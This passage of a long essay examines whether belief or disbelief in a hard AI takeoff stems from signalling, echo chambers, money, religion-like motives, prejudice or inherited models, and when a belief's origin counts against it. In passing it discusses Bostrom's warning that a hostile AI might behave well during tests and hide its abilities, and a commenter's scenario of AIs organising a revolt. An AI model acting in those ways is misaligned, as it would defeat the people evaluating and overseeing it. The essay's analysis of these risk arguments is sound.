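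The word "faith" is also too strong, because Newport knows that believers appeal to an argument about an intelligence explosion. He calls this a sleight of hand, because nobody knows how to make current systems build cutting-edge successors on their own. He added that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. That part of his objection has weakened since the laboratories reported their coding gains of 2026, although those gains fall well short of AI doing the research alone. Newport's complaint is that the argument is bad, and we have to examine the argument to judge whether he is right.

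A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that human brains can do things far beyond what language models can, using algorithms that someone could eventually run on chips. Several prominent critics of language models, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, still think superintelligence is plausible within 20 years. The researcher thought a talk about how to fence in a Tyrannosaurus would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning one. Another commenter was unimpressed by forecasts of superintelligence, because experts had also expected self-driving cars to spread quickly and have kept predicting that fusion reactors are 15 years away.

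Newport and the safety researcher also disagreed about a remark in the interview. When Klein mentioned critics who think AI progress is stalling, Yudkowsky described having to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport took this to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. The safety researcher took it as a point about technology: newcomers assume that if language models fail, nothing else will work, whereas people who have followed AI longer expect researchers to try another approach. Newport's reading supports a social explanation and the researcher's supports an evidential one, so the remark is weak evidence for either.

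### Signalling

Biologists use signalling theory to explain traits that seem wasteful, such as a peacock's tail, which is heavy and easy for predators to spot. Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* introduces the theory with one explanation of why the tail impresses mates, which is that only a strong, healthy bird could survive with it.

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser applies the theory to beliefs. In *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (2021), as in his earlier paper "Beliefs as Signals", he defines a signal as something that design or selection has shaped to communicate information, so that a receiver detects the signal and changes its behaviour in response. Selection can also happen through learning. Someone who gets a warmer welcome each time she voices an opinion may gradually learn to hold it.

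Funkhouser's short essay *Thoughts for Sale* (2022) compares the mind to the large bakeries where his father worked. Production staff made the bread, and sales staff persuaded people to buy it. Some beliefs help us get what we want because they are accurate, while others do well because they are popular, sound confident or mark us as members of a tribe. Funkhouser doesn't think people are aware of the second process. On *the signaling mind*, a page about his planned book, he says such beliefs are both genuine and literally signals, so a believer's sincerity is no evidence against signalling. He also discusses the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, which suggests why someone might adopt a useful belief rather than merely profess it.

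Only some beliefs can work as signals. Funkhouser excludes memories of particular events and beliefs about mundane matters such as the best route home, because people rarely discuss or display them. A signalling belief has to be common and lasting enough for others to draw conclusions from it, and they need to know what it indicates. People can infer that someone who denies climate change is a Republican only if they know that the two tend to go together. Belief in a hard takeoff could easily meet these conditions among rationalists, who often ask one another when they expect human-level AI. A stranger outside that community would learn very little about someone from the same belief.

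Inaccurate beliefs can also harm the people who hold them. In Funkhouser's example, skepticism about Covid may win a person friends, but it harms him if it leads him to refuse a vaccine. Being wrong about a hard takeoff has almost no effect on most people's daily lives, whether they expect one or dismiss the idea, so they have little practical reason to favour accuracy over signalling. People who change careers or spend their savings because of what they believe have much more to lose if they are wrong.

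Dan Williams, another philosopher, defends a broader hypothesis in *Socially adaptive belief*. He argues that people sometimes form beliefs according to how they unconsciously expect others to react, and that others often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. His later summary, Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), distinguishes beliefs that signal our traits and loyalties from beliefs that we benefit from spreading. A student who hopes that rationalists will think her brave and clever has a signalling reason to expect a hard takeoff. An engineer at an AI laboratory benefits if the public thinks the technology will transform the world, even if nobody cares what he believes. Williams also thinks that groups reward members who work hard to justify the preferred belief and shun those who challenge it.

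This last claim makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. If a community esteems people who produce clever defences of a hard takeoff, we would expect to find sophisticated arguments there, but we would also expect them if the believers were responding to evidence. The arguments therefore can't settle which explanation is right. A critic who suspects signalling has to check whether people's beliefs change when the rewards change.

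Even that is not straightforward, because a belief can also be a signal to oneself. *Showing our seams*, a reply to Funkhouser, points out that he had left out such beliefs, and his description of his book now allows for them. Someone might expect a catastrophe partly because expecting one proves to her that she can face hard truths, and her belief could persist after she lost her audience. Funkhouser and Williams take most of their examples from politics, religion and public health. The mechanism they describe is plausible and fairly specific, but showing that it affects beliefs about AI requires evidence about the people who hold them.

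### Bubbles and echo chambers

People can also go wrong because they never hear the best objections to what they believe. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways this happens. One is the epistemic bubble, a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in opera and avant-garde art, but he might not notice that his country was sliding into fascism. The fault is in the network, since each professor is trustworthy. A person who learns about AI only from thoughtful rationalists could miss the economists' objections in the same way.

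Bubbles can also make people overconfident. Hearing a second person agree is usually a good reason to become more confident, but not if that person is repeating the first. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and takes each copy of the headline as further confirmation. Similarly, if a person who believes in the Paleo diet chooses advisers because they believe in it too, she learns little from their agreement, even if each of them reached the conclusion independently.

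Treating repeated or selected agreement as independent evidence can make someone much too confident. Suppose Carla starts with even odds on a hard takeoff, and the agreement of one well-informed person has a likelihood ratio of 2. If five such people agree after thinking independently, the odds rise to 32 to 1, a credence of 0.97. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. If Carla chose all five because they agreed with her, her credence should stay at 0.5. She could make this mistake without any wish to please her friends.

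Nguyen notes, however, that most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves but had good reasons for choosing which specialists to trust, so their agreement is still some evidence. Rationalists who defer to someone on takeoff speeds may also have chosen well, but we cannot tell without knowing how they chose.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another much more than they trust outsiders, because they regard outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. Members must accept certain core beliefs, including the ones that justify the distrust. Nguyen builds on a study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media, gave his listeners a private vocabulary and explained away critics in advance. Outside criticism can burst an epistemic bubble by supplying what its members were missing, but it may strengthen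 an echo chamber, because members have learned to expect hostile criticism and treat it as proof that they were right.

The rationalist community has plenty of private vocabulary, such as "FOOM", but so does every technical field. The community fits the rest of the definition less well. Hanson rejected one of its central beliefs on one of its founding blogs and became one of its best-known participants. Other circles may be less tolerant of dissent. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to discount every critic in advance, as either poorly read or not very intelligent. Newport's description of believers as evangelical could have the same effect on his readers, who might then dismiss a patient argument as a sign of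 zeal.

Isolation is one of the more testable explanations, because researchers can record whom people read, follow and cite. But these records only show who is missing from the network. To detect an echo chamber, researchers also need to find out how much members trust the outsiders they do hear.

### One person in two situations

Signalling and isolation can occur separately or together. For example, a group that rewards a belief may drive away critics, and its members will then hear fewer objections.

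Imagine that Dana works at a policy institute in London. She has lunch with economists, has read Hanson and Thorstad, and can state their objections accurately. She also depends on invitations from a circle of donors and researchers who admire people willing to predict a hard takeoff, and her credence in one has gradually risen to 0.7 over several years. She is sincere, but she examines objections a little harder than she examines arguments her hosts would like.

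Suppose Dana lives in a remote village and works nights at a weather station. She found Yudkowsky's essays online, followed their links to other essays that agreed, and worked through the reasoning carefully. Her credence is also 0.7. She has never told anyone, since nobody she knows would be interested.

Dana in London is well connected, so sending her another critical paper would probably do little to change her belief. A job where nobody cared what she thought about AI might do more. Dana in the village has no audience to lose, but Thorstad's paper on diminishing returns would be new to her and could change her mind considerably. A critic who says both are in a bubble would therefore recommend the wrong remedy for Dana in London, while accusing both of signalling would be unfair to Dana in the village, who reasons honestly from incomplete information.

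### Money and career

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng listed several rewards for alarming people about AI. Like Andreessen, he accused AI companies of using fear to burden competitors with regulation, especially competitors that release their models openly. He wrote that alarm can also help entrepreneurs attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable. Warnings bring publicity and let a company or legislator pose as a savior. People can also build businesses that help others comply with new safety laws, and Ng accused a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, of this conflict of interest.

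Most of these rewards go to people who say that AI is dangerous, whatever they think privately. An executive could spread fear without believing it. But Ng describes how reward might also change the belief itself. He has seen people begin with mild warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time because they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. If he is right, the praise should come before the stronger claims, and someone could check this in a public figure's speeches and articles. However, the same order would also occur if progress in AI made an honest researcher both more famous and more worried.

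The explanation may account for the views of some executives, consultants and commentators, but it can't explain those of anonymous blog commenters or of Good, who wrote about the intelligence explosion when there was hardly any AI industry. It also mainly concerns catastrophe. An investor might like to hear that a product will transform the economy over ten years, which is compatible with a slow takeoff.

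Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says this is why he usually argues about the effects of policies instead. He also discloses that he strongly favours open-source AI. His own argument therefore applies to him too, because regulations he opposes would restrict work he supports.

### Models that people inherit from their field

People who enter a field learn its picture of how technology develops and interpret new events with that picture in mind. This group influence on belief does not depend on rewards or on an absence of critics.

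Many believers in transformative AI inherited the idea that computing power determines when it will arrive. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole brain from what scientists knew about the retina. He then extrapolated Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in the 2020s. Vinge cited him in 1993, and Kurzweil later brought this kind of forecast to a much larger audience. The rapid progress of the 2020s looked like a prediction coming true to people who had learned this idea decades ago. Economists learned different lessons from studying technologies such as electricity and computers, which took decades to affect productivity, and growth rates in rich countries, which have changed little in a century.

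Suppose rapid AI progress in the early 2020s was 50 percent likely if Moravec's model was roughly right and 10 percent likely if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 5. A programmer who began with a credence of 0.5 in the model should move to 0.83, and an economist who began at 0.1 should move to 0.36. Both have learned from the evidence, and the remaining gap comes from the fields they trained in.

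Whether this counts as a social cause or an evidential one depends on why each field adopted its model. A long record of growth data supports the economists' model. Moravec's forecast has matched events more closely than most, but people remember it partly for that reason, and Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Moravec's forecast was also about timing, so its success adds little to the case for a hard takeoff.

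### Religion

The science journalist John Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, describes belief in a coming intelligence explosion as a substitute for religion. Its followers are too smart to worship God, he writes, so they worship technology and hope that it will let them live forever. Horgan was the token skeptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil before hundreds of people he calls true believers. He considered the movement a harmless joke then. He now takes it seriously because of ChatGPT and because several of the world's richest men share some version of the belief and have influence with President Trump. He is still no more convinced that the Singularity will happen.

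One form of this explanation is that fear of death leads people without a religion to look for another promise of immortality. If so, belief should be most common among nonreligious people who fear death strongly. Psychologists could measure religiosity and fear of death without asking about AI. Kurzweil, who still maintains that science is about to conquer death, fits this explanation well, but Yudkowsky fits it poorly because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. A defender could reply that religions also describe an apocalypse, and that a person may find meaning in warning others about one. But if hope of eternal life and fear of extinction both confirm the explanation, it no longer predicts who will believe what.

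Much of Horgan's case is that two sets of beliefs resemble each other, since both include a transforming event, a prophet and life without end. These features would be present even if growth models alone had persuaded believers, so we can't infer the cause of the belief from them. "Cult" can also have a more definite meaning. Nguyen compares echo chambers to cults because, on the standard account, cults teach new members to distrust everyone outside, although some scholars of religion dispute that account. A critic who uses the word in this sense is claiming that believers are isolated, and should look for that distrust.

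Horgan also gives reasons that have nothing to do with psychology. At the summit he said that science had made little or no progress against cancer or schizophrenia and could not explain how brains make minds. In 2025 he saw no breakthroughs on any of these problems since the summit. These are arguments against expecting technology to advance everywhere at once, and their strength does not depend on whether believers are religious or afraid of death.

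### Hanson's charge of prejudice

Alongside his arguments about lumpy progress, Hanson has offered a psychological explanation of why people worry about AI. He thinks they are "othering" AIs, treating them as alien and threatening because they are different. In his view, the idea that AIs may become very capable and very unlike us, perhaps quickly, triggers a general fear of difference and a wish for control. He doesn't consider "hate" and "intolerance" too strong for this attitude. He calls it his "best one-factor model to explain opinion variance here", meaning the one cause he would choose if he had to explain the disagreement with a single cause.

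The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments, ignore property rights and pursue values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies that AIs differ from future humans in these ways, and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group.

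Hanson gives two reasons for his denial. He expects AIs to be fairly human, because developers will design them to fit into human jobs and because laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. He also expects future humans to be less like us than we imagine. Human values have changed enormously over history, mostly through competition and economic change rather than careful reflection, so even without AI our descendants may hold values that would horrify us.

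Carlsmith answers that fear of difference is sometimes justified. If Bob likes to murder people and is about to gain a great deal of power, keeping him away from your children isn't prejudice. The most worried people also lack some of the attitudes we would expect from prejudice. Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and don't mind that the AIs' minds would run on silicon. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have values like ours from the premise that developers will train them to fit into the economy. Hanson also assumes that laws protecting humans will still work if AIs hold most of the hard power.

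Carlsmith partly agrees with him about values. If future humans would have values that we would find horrifying even on reflection, it is hard to explain why we should control AIs but not our descendants. Carlsmith is uncomfortable with controlling either and thinks people who work on AI safety should be too. But he doesn't conclude that the fear of AI is a mistake.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he had missed part of the charge, which is that people who treat a group as alien also tend to imagine that its members are all alike and will act together. The commenter argued that smart people could unite and overpower everyone else, but don't, because they have different interests and little sense of belonging to one group. AIs might be equally divided, and an AI that tried to organise a revolt would risk exposure each time it approached another AI. Someone replied that this assumes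 many of the AIs are reliably on our side. If they aren't, humans might fare just as badly even if the AIs never all united.

Greater fear of AIs than of future humans is arbitrary only if AIs are no more dangerous, which is the question in dispute. Hanson has to show that they are no more dangerous before he can explain the belief as prejudice. Psychologists could test a weaker claim without settling that question, namely that people who are uneasy with unfamiliar groups give higher estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith's observation about AI welfare already counts somewhat against that claim.

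The charge also explains fear better than it explains beliefs about speed. Hanson says that hearing that AIs may improve quickly helps to set off the fear, so the person must already have taken the possibility of a fast takeoff seriously for some other reason.

### The same causes among skeptics

Each of these causes could also lead someone to dismiss a hard takeoff.

| Cause | A believer it might affect | A skeptic it might affect |
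|---|---|---|
| Signalling | A student who wants rationalists to think her brave | A professor who wants colleagues to think him sober |
| Isolation | A reader who has seen only essays by believers | A researcher who knows the idea only from films |
| Money and career | A founder whose warnings attract investors | An executive who fears a ban on his research |
| Emotional need | A man who hopes that AI will defeat death | A writer who can't bear the thought of a machine surpassing her |
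| Prejudice | Someone who distrusts any unfamiliar mind | Someone who thinks a mere machine could never match a person |
| Inherited model | A programmer who extrapolates computing power | An economist who extrapolates past growth |

Yampolskiy compiled many explanations of this kind in his survey of skepticism about AI risk. He gives most weight to conflicts of interest. An AI researcher's salary, stock options, reputation and funding may all depend on unobstructed development, so she finds it hard to accept that the product is unsafe. Yampolskiy compares the industry with tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that dismissed climate concerns despite knowing better. As a small piece of direct evidence, he reports that after he and a co-author published a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried that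 such publications might affect funding for AI research. Their worry shows that the incentive exists, but not that it changed their beliefs about the risk.

Other entries concern reputation. Some researchers prefer to keep quiet about the danger in case discussing it brings regulation or another "AI winter", a period of scarce funding. Others may fear that influential colleagues will retaliate. Yampolskiy also suspects that sensational media coverage has made researchers associate any mention of AI risk with *The Terminator*. People who raise the subject do risk ridicule, and he collected a long list of insults from published criticism, including "AI weenies", "technopanic" and "nerd Apocalypse". Someone who sees colleagues ridiculed has a reason to dismiss a hard takeoff in public, and signalling theory suggests how she might come to dismiss it sincerely.

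Yampolskiy takes from the researcher Seth Baum the idea that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth. It may be hard to feel capable and useful if computers are about to surpass you, so some people may reject the idea even if it is true. This explanation resembles the religious one, with wounded pride in place of the fear of death, but it is easier to test. Baum expects people to become more receptive once their sense of self-worth is secure, and an experimenter could try to make it secure. Yampolskiy also cites Baum for the difference between intellectual skepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicized skepticism, which has other motives. Both can lead to the same claim. For example, a company that wants to avoid a new law might tell legislators that any takeoff will be slow, and an economist might tell them the same thing because of the growth data.

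Several other items in the survey are complaints about competence. Yampolskiy objects that web developers and psychologists comment on AI risk without training in the subject, and he cites an essay against superintelligence by one such developer, Maciej Cegłowski. He adds that experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in its safety, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put emergency exits. These points are relevant to how much we should trust a skeptic, but they don't explain why the skeptic leans towards disbelief, since a person who knows nothing about AI safety could as easily be too frightened.

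The survey's argument is also partly circular. Yampolskiy defines skeptics as people who doubt the scientific consensus of the AI safety community, and he compares outright denial of AI risk with denial of climate change. But people often go into AI safety because they are already worried about AI, so their agreement should count for less than the same agreement among people who entered a field for other reasons. When skeptics point out that most AI researchers are not worried, Yampolskiy disputes the claim but also answers that voting doesn't determine what is true, which weakens his own appeal to consensus. He concedes that the evidence of risk from superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing systems, and that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about that risk.

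Yampolskiy's treatment of takeoff speed shows why a list of motives can't replace an argument. One of the objections he lists to worrying about AI is that a soft takeoff is more likely and will leave years to prepare. He replies that nobody knows the actual speed, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it gives no reason to think that a hard takeoff is probable. Someone who expects a slow takeoff because of diminishing returns could accept his point about prudence and keep the same credence.

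Ng thinks AI companies profit by exaggerating the danger, while Yampolskiy thinks they profit by denying it. Both could be right about different firms, or about the same firm at different times. A laboratory with a leading model might welcome a licensing law that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and then oppose a law that would pause its own training runs. We therefore can't predict a person's opinion from a financial interest until we specify which claim would earn that person money, and from whom. The prediction becomes useful when the interest changes. If a researcher moves from a company that gains from warnings to one that gains from reassurance, and her estimate of the risk falls within months while the evidence stays the same, money is a good explanation of at least one of her two opinions.

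## When the origin of a belief counts against it

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb attacking belief in superintelligence, and he published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He first disputed the arguments of Bostrom's book. Then he described the people who accept them, and urged his audience to distrust the idea because of its effect on believers and how they look to outsiders.

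His best objections to the arguments concern the feedback loop. He said a hard takeoff needs some feature of the AI's algorithm that the AI can optimise repeatedly to get better at improving itself. A surgeon can't become better at neurosurgery by operating on the part of her brain that is good at it, because brains are massively interconnected, and he thought AI systems might be too. He added that recent progress had come from training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, which left nothing to adjust short of retraining on more data. He expected a new AI to learn about the world by interacting with people, and therefore at a human pace.

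For the rest of the talk, Cegłowski relied on a distinction between the inside view, which judges an argument on its merits, and the outside view, which considers who is making it and in what setting. In his example, visitors in funny robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems ironclad, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so you conclude from experience that they belong to a cult. He saw belief in superintelligence as a religion too, with a godlike being, an urgent mission and a need for money. He also thought that enthusiasts give one another more credit for more outlandish ideas, because accepting such ideas shows the courage to follow an argument to its end.

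Someone who is easily persuaded learns little from finding the case for a hard takeoff persuasive, because he would probably find it persuasive even if it were wrong. Cegłowski calls himself incredibly persuadable. He used to drive home through rural Vermont listening to a radio show about fringe theories and become convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read alternative histories by various cranks. Each history convinced Alexander completely, and then so did the rebuttal. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he could not trust his own judgement about them.

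The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a reply in 2017. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answers the surgery objection by pointing out that a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart, whereas a person who invents a better neuron can't use it. Against the objection about learning at a human pace, it cites AlphaGo, which was about two years old when it beat Lee Sedol, who was 33. MIRI guessed that the two had played about as many games of Go, but AlphaGo had played millions against itself. AlphaGo's speed therefore answers Cegłowski only where a program can practise without people. MIRI conceded more on data, allowing that the methods of the time might not lead to self-improvement.

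MIRI also accepted that an idea's strangeness is evidence against it, but held that this matters much less once you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost, and could have known this only by examining the engineering. Similarly, if the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone could have objected that almost nobody in history had done such a thing. According to MIRI, a good counterargument works better against false claims than against true ones, whereas this objection would apply equally to Borlaug and to every crank who made the same prediction.

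Some of Cegłowski's case fails this test. He says that belief in superintelligence encourages grandiosity, megalomania and a hunger for other people's data, but these would be bad effects whether or not a superintelligence is coming. Rewards for outlandish ideas and a weakness for clever arguments are more relevant, because they can lead people to believe something false. MIRI replied that crazier ideas don't seem to attract more talent or funding, since researchers took more interest in Bostrom than in Kurzweil. Its reply about clever arguments was weaker. It advised studying the arguments, which doesn't help someone who has reason to think they will convince him whether or not they are sound.

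The Wright brothers are also an example chosen with hindsight. A gambler who bet against every would-be aviator before 1903 would have won nearly every time. MIRI answers that missing the exceptions is acceptable when ideas are easy to test, but could be fatal when they are not.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false because of how it arose. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is a poor reason to believe in a chemical structure, but later evidence showed that benzene does have a ring structure.

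In an essay from the 1940s, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis named a common form of the mistake "Bulverism", after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother answer that his father says so because he is a man. He realises that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's diagnosis that every belief has causes, and a reason is a special kind of cause, but the Bulverist credits himself with reasons and his opponent only with causes.

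Bulverism is a fallacy even when the psychology is accurate. The father may have argued about triangles to impress his wife, but what he said about them is still true. In the dispute about AI, a skeptic commits the fallacy if he assumes there will be no hard takeoff and then attributes belief in one to fear of death. So does a believer who assumes there will be a hard takeoff and attributes economists' doubts to wounded pride. Cegłowski avoids the fallacy because he argues against Bostrom's premises before he discusses the people who accept them, but someone who repeated only his remarks about robes and cults would commit it.

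### Debunking arguments

Sometimes, though, the origin of a belief is a good reason to doubt it. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should become less sure of it. Roger White (2010) starts *You just believe that because* with a more ordinary case. He believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. His memory both causes and justifies the belief, so knowing what caused a belief is not in itself a reason to doubt it.

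A debunking argument therefore has to show that the cause gives the belief no support. Applied to Carla, who believes in a hard takeoff, it might go as follows:

1. Carla believes in a hard takeoff because her friends approve of the belief.
2. Their approval would have led her to believe in it even if no hard takeoff were coming.
3. If a process would produce a belief whether or not the belief is true, the fact that it did so is no evidence for the belief.
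4. Carla has no other evidence for a hard takeoff.
5. Therefore, her belief lacks support.

The first premise requires evidence about Carla. The third seems right, since such a process has a likelihood ratio of 1. Critics often forget the fourth premise, but Carla may have read Yudkowsky and Hanson as well as talking to her friends. Most of the difficulty is in the second premise.

A hard takeoff would be in the future, so it can't have caused anyone's present belief. Tomorrow's rain can't cause a forecaster's belief today either, but the belief can still depend on whether it will rain, because today's air pressure affects both. For a hard takeoff, the corresponding facts are about AI research, such as how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much AI systems speed up the work. The second premise amounts to the claim that Carla would have been just as confident if these facts had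 been much less favourable to a hard takeoff.

The second premise is plausible for some believers and false for others. Good had no measurements of the returns on AI research in the 1960s, so he would probably have written much the same article even if such research soon ran out of improvements. But suppose an economist raised her credence in a hard takeoff after reading the 2026 calculations by Cunningham and colleagues. If Anthropic's staff had reported no gain in productivity, the estimated feedback would have been weaker and she would have had less reason to change her mind. The premise would be roughly true of Good and false of her, even though the two could have the same credence.

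Some beliefs also come with an explanation of why contrary evidence doesn't count. The philosopher John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares Bostrom's argument about AI risk with sceptical theism. Sceptical theists hold that suffering that looks pointless is not evidence against God, because God may have reasons that humans can't grasp. Bostrom warns that a hostile AI might behave well during tests so that people will trust it, and might hide some of its gains in ability. Good behaviour and modest test results would then be weak evidence of safety. Danaher thought this could be either an absurd consequence that refutes the position or another reason to worry.

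A believer who treats rapid progress as a sign of a hard takeoff, and slow progress as a sign that an AI is hiding something, would keep her belief even if no takeoff were coming. The second premise is therefore true of her. But Bostrom's warning does not require anyone to reason this way. As Danaher notes, it affects only what we can infer from the behaviour of AIs. It is no reason to ignore a shortage of chips or the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity in the semiconductor industry.

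The second premise can also be partly true. Perhaps Carla's friends would have talked her into the belief with a probability of 0.9 if the facts favoured a hard takeoff and 0.6 if they didn't. Her belief would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak support. A critic who shows that her friends influenced her has not shown that their influence was unrelated to the facts.

### What Carla should do when she learns of the influence

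Everyone has beliefs that depend on upbringing or acquaintances, so we can't reasonably give them all up. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the philosopher Katia Vavova set out to explain when such an influence should worry us. She begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. At Oxford he came to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept this distinction and Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

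In Vavova's main thought experiment, you join a study, watch a short video, and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the researchers write to say that half the participants saw hidden images in the video that made them read the data as favourable, but they won't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy obviously works, so you must have seen the ordinary video. There is about a 50 percent chance that you misread the data, and you can't rule this out by appealing to the conclusion you drew from them.

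Vavova derives from such cases the principle that you must revise your confidence, as far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the disputed belief or the arguments that led you to it. The mere possibility of error is not enough. The researchers who ran the study could conceivably have seen hidden images too, but they have no particular reason to think so.

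Suppose Carla learned about AI from LessWrong, then discovers that most of its readers expect a fast takeoff, while most economists who have heard the same arguments don't. Setting aside their views on takeoff speed, she thinks the two groups are about equally reliable. She then can't assume that she happened to join the group that is right. Independent evidence could justify favoring LessWrong, for example if its readers had predicted other AI developments more accurately than economists. Without such evidence, she should move towards the economists' view, and an economist in the equivalent position should move towards hers.

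Carla might object that careful people can reasonably disagree here, as the two analysts did about how much additional research helps. Vavova answers a general version of this objection by arguing that even if more than one conclusion is reasonable, an influence can make people break their own standards. Carla may believe in checking both sides equally, then discover that she looks up every footnote in Thorstad's paper and none in Yudkowsky's. She would then have reason to doubt her conclusion, even though someone else might have reached it properly.

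White thinks worries about a belief's origin are really worries about disagreement. On his view, Cohen's problem is that intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, or would if there were any graduate students there. Vavova replies that the worry can remain when nobody disagrees. If an evil dictator had brainwashed everyone into a belief, their agreement would not make it more reliable. So even if every AI researcher expected a hard takeoff, we would still need to ask how they came to expect it.

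### What remains after a successful debunking

Suppose the barometer in your hall points to rain, and you discover that the needle has been stuck for a month. The barometer no longer gives you a reason to expect rain, but you haven't learned that the day will be dry. You return to what you would think without it, based on the season and the view from the window.

A successful debunking has the same effect on Carla. If she began with a credence of 0.05 in a hard takeoff and her friends' approval alone took her to 0.7, she should return to 0.05, then adjust for any other evidence she has. The debunking alone doesn't justify going below 0.05. An economist who dismissed the idea only because his colleagues laughed at it should also return to his prior. That may raise his credence, but exposing his motives doesn't make a hard takeoff likely.

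The origin of a belief does count against it when the process that produced it leads to false beliefs more often than to true ones. If a needle points to rain mainly on dry days, its pointing to rain is evidence of a dry day. Cegłowski's enthusiasts reward outlandish ideas. But if an idea is outlandish because it is improbable, its low prior already reflects this, and lowering its probability again because the enthusiasts favor it would count the same fact twice.

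After a debunking, much depends on the prior, which people can also disagree about. MIRI acknowledges a long human tradition of expecting the world to be transformed soon, and most people in that tradition were wrong. It also accepts a low prior for the idea that our own time is pivotal. But it cites four past pivotal times from Hanson: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, the invention of agriculture, and industrialisation. These examples are a reason to keep the prior above zero, but they don't determine its value, and none of them took only months.

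### When an argument makes its source irrelevant

MIRI's claim that argument screens off authority comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist named Barry and a teenage delinquent named Charles each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener gives Barry's statement a probability of 90 percent and Charles's 10 percent. Then each presents a full technical case, equally good and with references that check out. If the listener can follow the technical details, Barry's fame should make at most a small difference.

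Yudkowsky explains why with a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

**truth of the claim → arguments and evidence → expert's belief**

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments tend to accept it. When we know only that an expert believes the claim, we infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. But once we have the arguments themselves, the expert's belief has nothing to add:

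P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

He illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. When it is on, the sidewalk has a 90 percent chance of being slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is therefore 9 percent. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, so the sprinkler is said to "screen off" the night.

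The atomic bomb shows how this can work for a frightening idea. Cegłowski opens his talk with the worry in 1945 that a nuclear test might set fire to the atmosphere. Like a hard takeoff, this was a prediction of a runaway reaction, and it must have sounded mad. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to trust the result, so nobody needed to ask whether the person who first raised the worry was a pessimist.

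The case for a hard takeoff is much harder to check, because assessing every premise would require understanding growth economics, computer hardware, machine learning and human evolution. Yudkowsky accepts that we can never stop relying on authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out. Hanson objected in the comments that full technical cases are rare outside a few fields, and that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Another commenter added years later that a single flaw can ruin an argument and a partial check may miss it. Popular cranks are good at winning over listeners who wrongly think they can follow the details.

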